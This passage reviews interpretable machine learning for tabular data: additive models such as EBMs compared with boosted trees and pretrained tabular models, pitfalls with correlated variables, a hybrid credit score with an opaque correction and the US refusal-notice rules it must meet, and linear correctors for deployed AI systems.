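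*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) returned to the pneumonia problem with an additive model that included two-variable terms. The model predicted about as well as the opaque models tested, and experts could see that its asthma term lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, probably for the same reason. Experts could then correct or remove these terms.

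Deleting the asthma column before training would be a less reliable fix, because the model might learn the same pattern from related columns, such as other breathing problems. Chang and colleagues describe this risk for race, whose effect a model can learn through a correlated variable such as postcode.

The asthma term stood out because any doctor knows that asthma is bad for the lungs. Other errors are harder to spot. In a dataset of intensive-care patients, Chang and colleagues found that the predicted risk of death dropped sharply where a measure of blood oxygen equalled 332. Doctors usually don't take this measurement for healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, which was 332. The EBM's curve showed the drop, so a reader could suspect that something was wrong with the data. A spline model, though also additive, could not bend so sharply, so it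 smoothed the drop out and underestimated the risk of patients with nearby values.

### What two large benchmarks compared

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on twenty tabular datasets, which gives broader evidence than one successful medical model. They tuned each kind of model and trained 68,500 models in total. They also examined the additive models' plots. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

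The word "strict" matters because the result contradicts the belief that only opaque models can be highly accurate, but is compatible with a small average loss of accuracy, or a large loss on some datasets. The seven rivals were the common models of 2024, when the team released the first version of the study. Mathias Kraus, a member of the team, had helped to create IGANN, an additive model built from neural networks that was among the best in the study. Billa and colleagues report that Kruschel and colleagues placed IGANN and the EBM on the frontier among recent additive models.

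The study by Billa and colleagues is much larger, but it compares interpretable methods only with one another, so it cannot measure the gap between them and opaque models. Of its 216 datasets, 137 are regression problems, where the target is a number, and 79 are classification problems with two classes. Nine of its sixteen entries are regression methods and seven are classification methods, and some methods, including the EBM, appear in both groups.

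For regression, Billa and colleagues found that EBMs had the best average rank. Three methods followed: IGANN, a form of polynomial regression, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Decision trees and plain linear models were in the last group. The order stayed largely the same when the researchers trained the models without a quarter of the range of target values and tested them on that quarter. The raw scores of EBMs and symbolic regression did not differ significantly, which is encouraging for anyone who prefers one formula to a set of curves.

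For classification there was no such order. EBMs had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly, but the other methods overlapped. Properties of a dataset, such as its size and how strongly its variables correlate with the target, also gave little help in choosing a method, so a developer with a yes-or-no problem has to try several.

The timing results bear on Rudin's hope that better search will find simple models that Breiman's methods missed. GOSDT, one of the classification methods, searches for a provably optimal sparse tree instead of choosing one split at a time. In this benchmark, it took about a hundred times as long to train as an ordinary tree method, and its trees were smaller but slightly less accurate. The ordinary trees were already fairly readable, since they had a maximum depth of six.

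### The gap to boosted trees

For years, the opaque models to beat on tables have been boosted trees, especially XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares EBMs with two of them on 40 datasets. EBMs had the best average rank, 2.75, against 2.80 for LightGBM and 3.20 for XGBoost. On the 24 real-world datasets, LightGBM was narrowly ahead, with an average AUC of 0.9094 against 0.9080 for EBMs and 0.9079 for XGBoost. Given pairs of one positive and one negative case, LightGBM would on average rank about 14 more in every 10,000 correctly than EBMs would.

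The paper's purpose was to introduce two compact, readable models, so its authors had little reason to favour EBMs. Their own models trailed the three leaders by an average of 0.006 to 0.014 AUC. The tradeoff between performance and interpretability was almost invisible between EBMs and boosted trees, but it reappeared with these more compact models.

Other comparisons have found similar results. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) reports that an EBM with two-variable terms predicted the cost of car-insurance claims slightly better than XGBoost. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review of 143 papers and 430 datasets, found no significant average difference in performance between additive models and neural networks. However, it notes a lack of comparisons with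 newer kinds of network, such as transformers, and these newer kinds have since improved the most.

### Pretrained models in late 2026

Unlike the models above, a pretrained tabular model needs no further training to make predictions on a new table. Its developers train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, on a vast number of tables, most of them synthetic. A user then gives it a whole training table, including the labels, together with the new rows, and it predicts the missing labels directly. TabPFN was the first well-known model of this kind. Such models have no curves to plot, and each prediction depends on the network's weights and on all the rows in the table at once.

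TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, rates methods by Elo, the system used for chess players, with a random forest on default settings fixed at 1,000. The table gives the figures from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), published at the end of October. The last column is the average percentage by which the best method on each dataset would reduce the listed method's error.

| Method | Type | Elo | Possible error reduction |
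|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | pretrained | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 | pretrained | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | pretrained | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,410 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 1,359 | 17.8% |

The benchmark tuned the boosted trees' settings and combined several versions of each, so the comparison used strong versions of them. On the usual Elo scale, a method that is Δ points ahead should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). TabPFN-3.5 leads LightGBM by 449 points, so it should do better on about 93% of datasets.

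Elo measures how often a method wins, and a method can win often by tiny amounts. The last column helps show the size of the gains. The best method would cut LightGBM's error by 17.1% and TabPFN-3.5's by 7.6%, so TabPFN-3.5's error is very roughly 0.829 / 0.924 = 0.90 of LightGBM's, or about a tenth lower. Where boosted trees reach an AUC of 0.90, TabPFN-3.5 would reach about 0.91. This gain is several times the difference between LightGBM and EBMs in the 40-dataset comparison, but it is still modest for many purposes.

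EBMs probably trail the leaders by more than boosted trees do. When TabArena launched in 2025, they ranked below all three boosted-tree packages, and no EBM is among the methods that Cheng and colleagues list with Elo ratings above 1,340. If EBMs rate below that, they are at least 519 points behind TabPFN-3.5 and should lose to it on about 95 datasets in 100. These rankings are less favourable to EBMs than the results in which they matched boosted trees. The difference could come from the choice of datasets, the amount of tuning, or small but regular losses, which lower an Elo rating more than an average AUC.

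The ranking of the top models is less certain than their lead over the rest. Kong (2026) announced in *Mitra-v2* that Amazon's model of that name led all single models on TabArena, but Cheng and colleagues list it ninth. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the model's developers, ranks a slower variant of TabPFN-3.5 first. These companies have products to promote, but all of their rankings put pretrained models in the lead.

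The size of the lead varies with the benchmark. Cheng and colleagues report that TabPFN-3.5's expected win rate over LightGBM falls to 79% for classification and 77% for regression on BeyondArena. Some of that benchmark's 142 datasets have test cases from a later period or from different groups than the training cases. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets. Pretrained models were the strongest family, but boosted trees and well-tuned simple neural networks remained competitive and often did best when time or computing was limited.

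BeyondArena has no EBMs, but it includes linear models, the most familiar additive models. A tuned linear model should lose to a tuned LightGBM on 91% of the regression datasets and 75% of the classification datasets. This fits Billa and colleagues' finding that the choice of method matters more for regression. It also shows how much of an additive model's accuracy comes from its ability to fit nonlinear effects.

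These results weaken the case that readable models sacrifice no accuracy on tables. They also complicate the argument that small samples favour simple models. A pretrained model is flexible but has already learned from many other tables what real patterns tend to look like, so it may need fewer rows. Of TabArena's 51 datasets, 29 have under 10,000 rows. Noise still limits how much any model can gain, but Rudin's claim that equally accurate simple models are common now requires them to match stronger opaque models.

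Some researchers are trying to make the new networks easier to interpret. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* describes a transformer for tables designed to show each variable's separate effect, and reports that it can match opaque models. These effects don't fully explain a prediction, though, if the network also uses combinations of variables.

### Correlated variables

Readable curves can also mislead. Suppose a table has two columns that carry the same information, such as age and year of birth, and their contributions for some patient should sum to 1.0. An EBM that removes a tenth of the residual at each step gives 0.1 to age, then 0.09 to year of birth, then 0.081 to age, and so on. The totals approach 0.53 and 0.47. A greedy algorithm that always picks whichever variable fits slightly better could give age the full 1.0 and year of birth nothing. The two models would make identical predictions,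 but a reader of the second might conclude that year of birth doesn't matter.

Chang and colleagues built a greedy version of the EBM and trained both versions on COMPAS data about re-arrest. The greedy model's loss was only 0.5% higher overall, but its curve for race was almost flat, whereas the ordinary EBM's showed clear differences between racial groups. A flat curve for race is therefore not evidence that a model's predictions are unrelated to race.

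A model that relies on a few variables can also hurt small groups, for whom a neglected variable may be important. The greedy model's loss was 6% higher for Asian defendants, but there were only 31 of them. The evidence is better in census data on income, where the greedy model's loss was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". Researchers who measure interpretability by counting variables would prefer the greedy model in both cases.

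A simulation that Zhang and colleagues discuss shows why accuracy isn't enough to tell which curves to believe. The outcome depends directly on three variables, X₁, X₅ and X₆, but X₅ is almost exactly the square of a fourth, X₃. An additive model given X₁, X₅ and X₆ had an average error of 0.528. Replacing X₅ with X₃ raised the error to 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation in each figure between runs (about 0.01). An analyst with real data could easily choose the model with X₃ and wrongly attribute X₅'s direct effect to it.

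The curves in all these models are still faithful to the model, so someone who wants to check or contest a prediction can rely on them. But it is a mistake to read them as facts about the world, such as what causes a disease. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that a single stable set of curves may be enough for automating a decision, but not for gaining insight into the data.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

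- **Centring:** each curve must average zero over the data. This prevents the model from adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another, but does nothing about correlated variables.
- **A penalty on correlated curves:** training discourages two curves from rising and falling together. With two identical variables, the model then keeps one of them, and the choice is arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues also found that the curves could remain related in ways that a measure of linear correlation doesn't detect.
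- **Spreading the credit:** Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based additive models such as EBMs, which tend to show some effect for every relevant variable and follow sudden jumps in the data.
- **Showing several models:** Zhang and colleagues favour giving experts a range of equally accurate models, so that they can see which curves change from one to the next.

The last remedy most accurately reflects what the data can establish, but a doctor who had forty curves would now have several versions of each to check.

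### Variables that interact

The other difficulty arises when one variable changes the effect of another. Bicycle rentals, for example, peak during the morning and evening commutes on working days but have one broad peak around midday on days off. A purely additive model has only one curve for the hour of the day, so it averages the two patterns and describes neither kind of day well.

Adding a surface for hour and working day together corrects the prediction but makes the model harder to read. In the bicycle model that *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) examines, the hour appears in one curve and seven surfaces, and a reader has to combine all eight to learn its effect. Each surface's contribution also belongs to two variables jointly, so the prediction no longer splits into one amount per variable.

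The paper proposes a model called CALM, which uses two or more curves for a variable, with a rule for when each applies. The hour gets one curve for working days and another for days off. To find these rules, the training algorithm first fits an opaque model, normally boosted trees, and looks for variables whose effect depends on other variables. It then fits the curves to the data and discards the opaque model. CALM can't represent an interaction that the opaque model didn't learn.

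On the bicycle data, this closed 83% of the gap in error between the purely additive model and the one with surfaces. Across 24 datasets, CALM never did worse than the purely additive baseline, and it matched or beat an EBM with two-variable terms on more than half. It needed about eight more curves than an ordinary additive model. In a small study that tested understanding, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from CALM's plots than from heat maps of surfaces.

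*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a pretrained model to choose which combinations of variables an additive model should include, and reports better predictions than with combinations chosen by FAST. With only four combinations added, EBMs ranked ahead of XGBoost on a collection of regression datasets.

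## A readable credit score with an opaque correction

A lender that wants the accuracy of boosted trees can keep its scorecard as the primary model and train the trees to correct it, as in the rent example, where an opaque model adjusted a simple rule. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) studied a score of this kind in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*. People with thin credit files have little or no record of borrowing, so a scorecard has few of its usual inputs.

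### How the two parts combine

The model makes a prediction in five steps:

1. **First estimate.** A logistic regression estimates p, the probability of default. Each variable enters in bins, and each bin gets a number called its weight of evidence: the logarithm of its share of all non-defaulters divided by its share of all defaulters. A bin with 30% of the non-defaulters and 10% of the defaulters gets ln 3, or about 1.1. Each variable has one coefficient, so an auditor can look up what any answer contributes.
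2. **Residual.** Subtracting p from the actual outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) leaves the residual. Someone who defaulted after an estimate of 0.3 has a residual of 0.7. XGBoost learns to predict residuals with 300 to 500 small trees. Its prediction is r̂.
3. **Weight.** The model multiplies r̂ by a weight α, which is largest when the scorecard is least certain.
4. **Sum.** The model adds the weighted correction to p and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1.
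5. **Calibration.** A final adjustment, Platt scaling, brings the probabilities closer to observed frequencies without changing the order of applicants.

The weight and the sum are:

α = α_min + (α_max − α_min) · [4p(1 − p)]^γ

combined estimate = p + α · r̂

On the study's African data, cross-validation selected α_min = 0.2, α_max = 0.8 and γ = 1. The correction therefore gets a weight of 80% when p is 0.5, and little more than 20% when p is close to 0 or 1. Kanziga and colleagues also kept the trees shallow, because deeper ones would let the correction dominate.

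### The interpretability ratio

To measure how much of a prediction comes from the scorecard, Kanziga and colleagues use this ratio:

ρ = p / (p + |α · r̂|)

They call a prediction fully interpretable if ρ is at least 0.9, partially interpretable from 0.7 up to 0.9, and "ML-driven" below 0.7. They describe these thresholds as indicative, with no theory behind them. Here are two invented applicants, with the weights chosen on the African data:

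| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard's estimate of default, p | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Weight, 0.2 + 0.6 × 4p(1 − p) | 0.584 | 0.584 |
| Predicted residual, r̂ | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Weighted correction | +0.088 | +0.088 |
| Combined estimate | 0.888 | 0.288 |
| Ratio, ρ | 0.901 | 0.695 |
| Region | fully interpretable | ML-driven |

Both applicants receive the same correction but fall in opposite regions, because the ratio compares the correction with p and A's p is four times as large. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that the formula mechanically ties the fully interpretable region to high predicted probabilities, and that the ratio depends on which outcome the lender codes as 1. If the lender had modelled repayment instead of default, A's estimate would be 0.20 and the correction would be −0.088, which would put A in the ML-driven region even though the decision was the same.

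They suggest computing the ratio on the log-odds scale instead. That would treat A and B more alike, but the ratio would be zero for anyone with an estimate of 0.5, however small the correction, because the log-odds of 0.5 are zero.

### What the correction gained

The study uses two datasets. One covers 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan, about 22% of whom defaulted the next month. The other is a survey of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. It has no data on loans, so the model instead predicts whether a person has a bank account, and 14% did. Kanziga and colleagues use account ownership as a stand-in for a lender's decision about whom to consider at all, because they found no public African data on default that also recorded gender, education, location and country. They caution that the survey results don't measure default risk, so the study tests the design as a credit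 score in the usual sense only on the Taiwanese data.

| AUC on test data | Scorecard alone | XGBoost alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, default | 0.719 | 0.775 | 0.776 |
| East Africa, bank account | 0.854 | 0.873 | 0.869 |

The correction clearly improved on the scorecard in both cases. It was 0.001 ahead of XGBoost in one and 0.004 behind in the other, differences that could be due to chance. Among the third of African test cases with the thinnest files, AUC rose from 0.782 to 0.840, a much larger gain than in the whole sample. But only about 37 of those 1,559 people had an account, so the estimate is imprecise.

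The design therefore kept nearly all of XGBoost's accuracy, but it may not have needed an opaque part to do so. The comparison includes no EBM or other modern additive model, and EBMs have matched boosted trees on many tabular datasets. A scorecard with better curves might have closed much of the gap.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, also improved, falling from 0.158 for the African scorecard to 0.085 for the calibrated combination, but Platt scaling on the scorecard alone brought it to 0.088. Kanziga and colleagues say that the trees improved the ranking and that calibration accounts for most of the improvement in the probabilities.

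### Who gets the readable predictions

Most people in both datasets were in the least readable region:

| Region | Taiwan: share | Taiwan: defaulted | East Africa: share | East Africa: had an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully interpretable | 6.3% | 69.5% | 6.4% | 53.8% |
| Partially interpretable | 28.6% | 33.4% | 34.1% | 19.7% |
| ML-driven | 65.1% | 12.5% | 59.4% | 6.5% |

Kanziga and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the scorecard still determines the highest-stakes decisions, which are in the top row. This reasoning works for Taiwan, where the people in that row are likely to default and a lender would probably refuse them. In the African data, a high probability is favorable because the people in the top row are the most likely to have an account. Those a lender would turn away are mostly in the ML-driven region, where explanations are weakest.

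The share of people in the ML-driven region also varies by background. It is 66% for rural respondents and 48% for urban ones, 68% for people with at most primary education and 36% for those with more, and nearly the same for men and women. Part of these gaps may come from the formula itself, because the ratio tends to be higher for people with high estimates, and coding the outcome the other way round would change who counts as hard to explain.

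The training method probably enlarges the ML-driven region too. Kanziga and colleagues gave the rarer outcome extra weight, so that the 14% with accounts counted as much in total as the 86% without. This multiplies the odds by about six, so someone with a true 10% chance of having an account gets an estimate of about 40%. The trees then have to lower that estimate. If r̂ is −0.30, the weighted correction is about −0.23 and the ratio is 0.63. That puts the person in the ML-driven region even if the trees capture no pattern that the scorecard missed. Much of the correction seems to have been of this kind, because adding the trees without calibration already lowered the Brier score to 0.092. A lender could avoid the problem by calibrating the scorecard before training the trees.

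### What a refused applicant can be told

Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose estimated probability of default is above 0.25. Using the scorecard alone, the lender would accept applicant B, at 0.20, but the correction raises the estimate to 0.288, so the lender refuses B. Listing the scorecard's most damaging factors as the reasons would mislead B, because the scorecard's estimate was below the limit. The ratio doesn't reliably identify such cases. If the scorecard's estimate is 0.24 and the correction adds 0.02, ρ is 0.92, but the "fully interpretable" refusal still depends on the trees.

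In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains the main federal rule on refusals, the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. For consumer credit, it requires the following:

- The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application.
- A refusal must come with specific reasons, or with notice of the right to request them within 60 days.
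- The reasons must include the principal ones. It is not enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and that the lender may not omit any principal factor. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The comment also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

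The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties when the lender relied on a credit report. According to the Federal Reserve, the lender must identify the agency that supplied the report, state that the agency did not make the decision, and tell the applicant about the right to a free copy. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. The lender must still give its own reasons for refusal in addition to those factors.

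For applicant B, a notice based only on the scorecard would probably break the accuracy requirement, since it could omit the decisive factors. Under the official interpretation, lenders that combine a score with human judgement must draw their reasons from the component the applicant failed, or from both if the score was inconclusive and a person then refused the loan. The interpretation doesn't cover two models added together, but the analogy suggests drawing reasons from both.

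A notice in the Federal Register (2025) withdrew two CFPB circulars that gave more specific guidance on algorithms, but the regulation and its requirement of accurate reasons remain. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) concerned lenders whose algorithms were too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. The later circular told lenders that they could not choose reasons from the CFPB's sample checklist if those reasons were inaccurate. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises amendments made in April 2026, which removed liability for practices with unequal effects and changed other parts of the regulation, but it lists no change to refusal notices.

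Colorado will require more from January 1, 2027. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks must then disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct errors. Data access would help an applicant whose file contains a mistake, but it would not tell applicant B which correct facts the trees had used.

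For those facts, Kanziga and colleagues use TreeSHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a tree model's prediction among its inputs. On average, the most important input to the African correction was having no mobile phone, followed by age. These two kept their ranks in all 500 random resamplings of the test cases, and the top five inputs stayed the same in 74% of them. Because these results are averages over 2,796 people with the trained model held fixed, they don't show that the four reasons sent to one applicant would stay the same if the model were retrained.

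### When both parts use the same variable

Such a notice must also account for variables that appear in both parts. In the African model, living in Kenya raises the scorecard's estimate because Kenyans in the data are relatively likely to have bank accounts. But for Kenyans in the ML-driven region, the country variable lowers the correction by an average of 0.055. These people are often rural or less educated, and the scorecard's Kenyan average is too high for them. An auditor who read only the scorecard would overestimate how much living in Kenya raises their overall estimate.

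As in the rent example, the sum doesn't determine how the two parts share an effect. For any function h that both the readable part g and the correction r can represent:

g(x) + r(x) = [g(x) + h(x)] + [r(x) − h(x)]

Moving h between the scorecard and the correction leaves every prediction unchanged. Suppose each late payment raises the combined risk by three points. The scorecard might add three and the correction nothing, or the scorecard might add five and the correction subtract two. The scorecard might even subtract one while the correction adds four, which would make late payments look like a good sign to anyone reading the scorecard. Testing the predictions can't distinguish these models. The same ambiguity can arise when a readable rule corrects an opaque model, or when an image model adds an unnamed residual to its named concepts.

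Fitting the scorecard first and then freezing it determines how each effect is divided between the scorecard and the correction, with the scorecard capturing as much as it can represent alone. Its coefficients then have a definite meaning, but they describe the best scorecard without a correction, not how the combined model responds. Kanziga and colleagues also tried a version that gives the scorecard only demographic facts and gives the correction those facts plus job type and phone access. This doesn't fully separate the two parts, because the correction still uses the demographic facts.

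The readable part of such a model may contribute little to its accuracy. *AMBIT* (Wang, 2025) predicts hourly taxi trips between zones of New York with a "gravity" formula, in which traffic rises with the attractions in each zone and falls with distance, and then uses boosted trees to correct it. The combined model explained 65.6% of the variation in trips, while XGBoost without the formula explained 65.9%. The formula alone did worse than always predicting the average, so the trees must have supplied nearly all the accuracy, even though the design is built around the formula.

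Distance also had opposite effects in the two parts. It lowered the formula's prediction but often raised the correction, because the formula underestimated some long trips. Wang gave the trees the formula's prediction as an input. This spread importance further across related variables, so Wang treats the importance rankings as qualitative.

### Expressing the correction as a change in the scorecard

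One way to make the correction readable is to translate it into the language of the primary model. Sobieczky, Mahmoud and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI by BAPC*, do this by fitting the primary model twice. BAPC stands for "Before and After correction Parameter Comparison", and it works as follows:

1. Fit the readable model, with parameters θ, to the training data.
2. Train an opaque model on the residuals. Its predicted residual is ε̂, and the final prediction is the sum of the two models' outputs.
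3. For the case that needs explaining, take the training cases close to it and subtract ε̂ from their outcomes. Leave all other outcomes alone.
4. Fit the readable model again to these adjusted outcomes, which gives parameters θ′.
5. Report θ − θ′ as the explanation. It describes the correction as a change in parameters that people already understand.

The adjustment has to be local. If a linear model adjusted every outcome, the change in its parameters would be

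θ − θ′ = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ ε̂

where X is the table of inputs. Least squares leaves residuals that have no linear relation to the inputs. If the opaque model predicts those residuals well, this expression is close to zero, and the explanation would be that nothing had changed.

An invented example shows the method and its limits. Electricity use on five days, from coldest to hottest, is 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4 units, because people heat their homes on cold days and cool them on hot ones. The best straight line is flat at 2. On the hottest day the opaque model correctly adds 2. Adjusting all five outcomes would give the same flat line. Adjusting only the hottest day's outcome, from 4 to 2, changes the refitted slope to −0.4 per step, so θ − θ′ is a slope of +0.4 and a small rise in the line's overall level. The explanation is that the correction acts as if electricity use rose with temperature near this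 day, which it does.

However, the change in parameters reproduces only 1.2 of the 2 units that the opaque model added. Under Sobieczky and colleagues' fidelity criterion, the gap between the actual correction and its translation must be smaller than a chosen fraction of the primary model's error. Here the gap is 0.8 and the error is 2, so the fraction would have to be above 0.4. If the developer also adjusted the second-hottest day, the translation there would be +0.5, but the actual correction was −1. The developer therefore has to check the size of the neighbourhood.

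BAPC leaves the prediction unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but its explanation is post-hoc and can be unfaithful. Sobieczky and colleagues intend it for small corrections. For applicant B, BAPC might show that among similar people the correction acts like a heavier penalty for late payments. A lender could put that explanation in a notice if it passed the fidelity check.

### Making the correction linear too

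Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, instead make the correction itself readable. Their method, TICL³, relies on TabICLv2, a pretrained tabular model like those that lead the benchmarks, but the final prediction comes from a linear formula:

1. Fit one linear model for the whole dataset, using the pretrained model's predictions as its targets.
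2. For each new case, find up to 400 training cases that the pretrained model represents in a similar way.
3. Fit a second linear model to what the first leaves unexplained in those cases, giving the most similar ones more weight.
4. Add the two sets of coefficients together and use the result to predict.

This removes the ambiguity about shared effects for anyone who only wants to read the final formula. If the general coefficient for late payments is 0.04 and the local correction is −0.01, the applicant's coefficient is 0.03, the same as if the general coefficient were 0 and the correction 0.03. In one test on ten datasets, the local model alone was right on 90.2% of cases and the combination on 89.9%, so adding the general model did not improve accuracy. However, the combination gave an explanation for every case, whereas the local model alone had only zero coefficients for about a third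 of them.

Eisenberg and colleagues compared accuracy on four collections of classification datasets:

| Accuracy | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| TICL³ | 85.6% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| CatBoost | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| EBM | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |

TICL³ performed 0.3 to 1.6 points worse than the pretrained model but beat both boosted trees and EBMs on average. The researchers limited training sets to 1,600 rows, which may have favoured methods that draw on a pretrained model.

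A variable's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. With a coefficient of 0.03 and an average of one late payment, an applicant with three would have 0.03 × 2 = 0.06 added to the default score. The contributions plus a baseline add up exactly to the linear score, but not to the final probability, which the method clips and rescales. The CFPB's interpretation lets lenders choose reasons in a similar way, by finding where an applicant's points fell furthest below average.

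But each applicant gets a different formula. Two people with the same late payments can receive different penalties because the pretrained model matched them with different past borrowers. A small change in one person's data can also alter the match. The coefficients don't reliably identify the variables that produced the outcome, either. In simulations where Eisenberg and colleagues knew which variables mattered for each case, TICL³ scored 0.54 on a scale where 1 means finding exactly the right ones. LIME, a post-hoc method applied to the pretrained model, averaged about 0.71.

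A variable with a coefficient of zero can also affect the result by helping to select the similar cases. The model might use an applicant's address to choose which borrowers to compare them with, yet give address no weight in the final formula. US lenders must disclose the factors they "actually considered or scored", but the official interpretation doesn't settle whether this includes a factor used only to choose the comparison group.

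## Readable corrections to an opaque model already in use

Retraining an opaque model to fix its mistakes requires the original data and a lot of computing power, and it can create new errors. Another option is to leave the model as it is and attach a small correction, like the rule about fifth-floor flats in the rent example.

Alexander Gorban and Ivan Tyukin, mathematicians at the University of Leicester, call such an attachment a corrector. Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016), in *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, proposed one that works as follows:

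1. For each case, the corrector collects numbers from the deployed system. These can include its inputs, internal signals and outputs.
2. People, or another system, label some past cases as errors.
3. A short calculation finds a linear rule that puts the errors on one side of a boundary and the normal cases on the other.
4. When a new case falls on the error side, the corrector changes the output, for instance by cancelling an alarm.

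Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018), in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, add that a corrector should not spoil correct answers and that later corrections should not undo earlier ones. The original model stays intact, so an operator can remove the corrector at any time.

With enough dimensions, a linear rule can usually separate a single point from its neighbours, even though a straight line on a flat page can't cut off a point surrounded by others without taking some of them too.

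### Why one error is easy to separate

The 2016 paper proves this for a simple case. Suppose the normal cases are M points drawn independently and uniformly from a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the error is one more point drawn in the same way. For any ε between 0 and 1, the probability that a flat boundary separates the error from all M normal cases is at least

(1 − (1 − ε)^n) · (1 − ρ^n / 2)^M, where ρ = √(1 − (1 − ε)²)

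The left-hand factor is the probability that the error lies within ε of the ball's surface. If it does, we can draw a flat boundary perpendicular to the line from the centre to the error, at a distance of 1 − ε from the centre. This boundary cuts off a cap that contains the error and takes up at most ρ^n / 2 of the ball. The right-hand factor is therefore a lower limit on the probability that all M normal cases fall outside the cap.

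Both factors depend heavily on the number of dimensions. Here are the values for ε = 0.2, which makes ρ = 0.6, and a billion normal cases:

| Dimensions | Chance that the error is near the surface | Largest share of the ball in the cap | Normal cases expected in the cap, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 18% | 180 million |
| 10 | 89% | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 50 | 99.999% | 0.0000000004% | 0.004 |

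In 50 dimensions, almost all of the ball's volume is close to its surface, so the error is almost certainly close to the surface too. The cap around the error is so small that probably none of even a billion normal cases will fall inside it. The chance of cleanly separating the error from the normal cases is at least 99.6%.

*Augmented Artificial Intelligence* (Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin, 2018) gives a stronger result, which covers every point in a set at once. In 100 dimensions, there is a better than 99% chance that every one of 2.7 million random points can be separated from all the others.

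Real data don't fill a ball evenly. In simulations with 10,000 points in 10 dimensions, Gorban and colleagues found that a simple linear rule could isolate 27% of points drawn from a cube and 16% of those drawn from a normal distribution. In 30 dimensions, the figures were 99.9% and 98%.

### The pedestrian test and cascades

The same 2016 paper tested correctors on VGG-11, a neural network used to detect pedestrians in images. VGG-11 is a design from the 2010s, so the test is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers took 4,096 internal signals from one of the network's last layers and looked for linear rules that would cancel false alarms while keeping correct detections.

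A rule that assumed the data evenly filled a ball cancelled about 2% of 114,000 correct detections to remove a single false alarm. Fisher's linear discriminant, a method from classical statistics, allows for signals that vary by different amounts or move together. It removed each of 25 randomly chosen false alarms without cancelling any of the correct detections.

The researchers then trained a new linear rule for each of several street videos:

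| Video | False alarms before | False alarms after | Correct detections before | Correct detections after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 31 | 0 | 490 | 489 |
| ETH | 9 | 0 | 4,288 | 4,170 |

On the ETH video, the corrector removed nine false alarms but also discarded correct detections of 118 pedestrians, which would be a bad tradeoff in a driverless car.

When one rule has to handle many errors, it tends to cancel more correct answers. Gorban and his colleagues therefore suggest grouping similar errors and building a corrector for each group. A developer can then treat the corrected system as a new system and add another corrector, repeating this to form a cascade. They expect developers to eventually retrain the original model on the cascade's answers, partly because a long cascade disturbs the regular structure that the theorems assume. A cascade is also harder to follow than a single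 rule, since several correctors may have changed the same output.

### Known errors and new ones

Removing known errors is much easier than catching new ones. The separation theorem applies to correct answers as well as errors, so a linear rule could isolate a correct detection as easily as a false alarm. A clean separation is therefore no evidence that the errors have anything in common. The boundary in the 50-dimensional example leaves the normal cases unchanged because it cuts off a very small region, so it would also miss nearly every new error that didn't closely resemble the old one.

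*High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues, 2021) defines a corrector's ability to generalise as its ability to recognise errors it has never seen. The table above doesn't measure this, because each rule had learned from false alarms in the same video. In another video, filmed in Nottingham, Fisher's method removed clearly more false alarms than the researchers had used to build the rule, which is some evidence that it generalises. But neighbouring frames often show the same lamp post or parked bicycle, so the result is little evidence that the rule would work on a different street.

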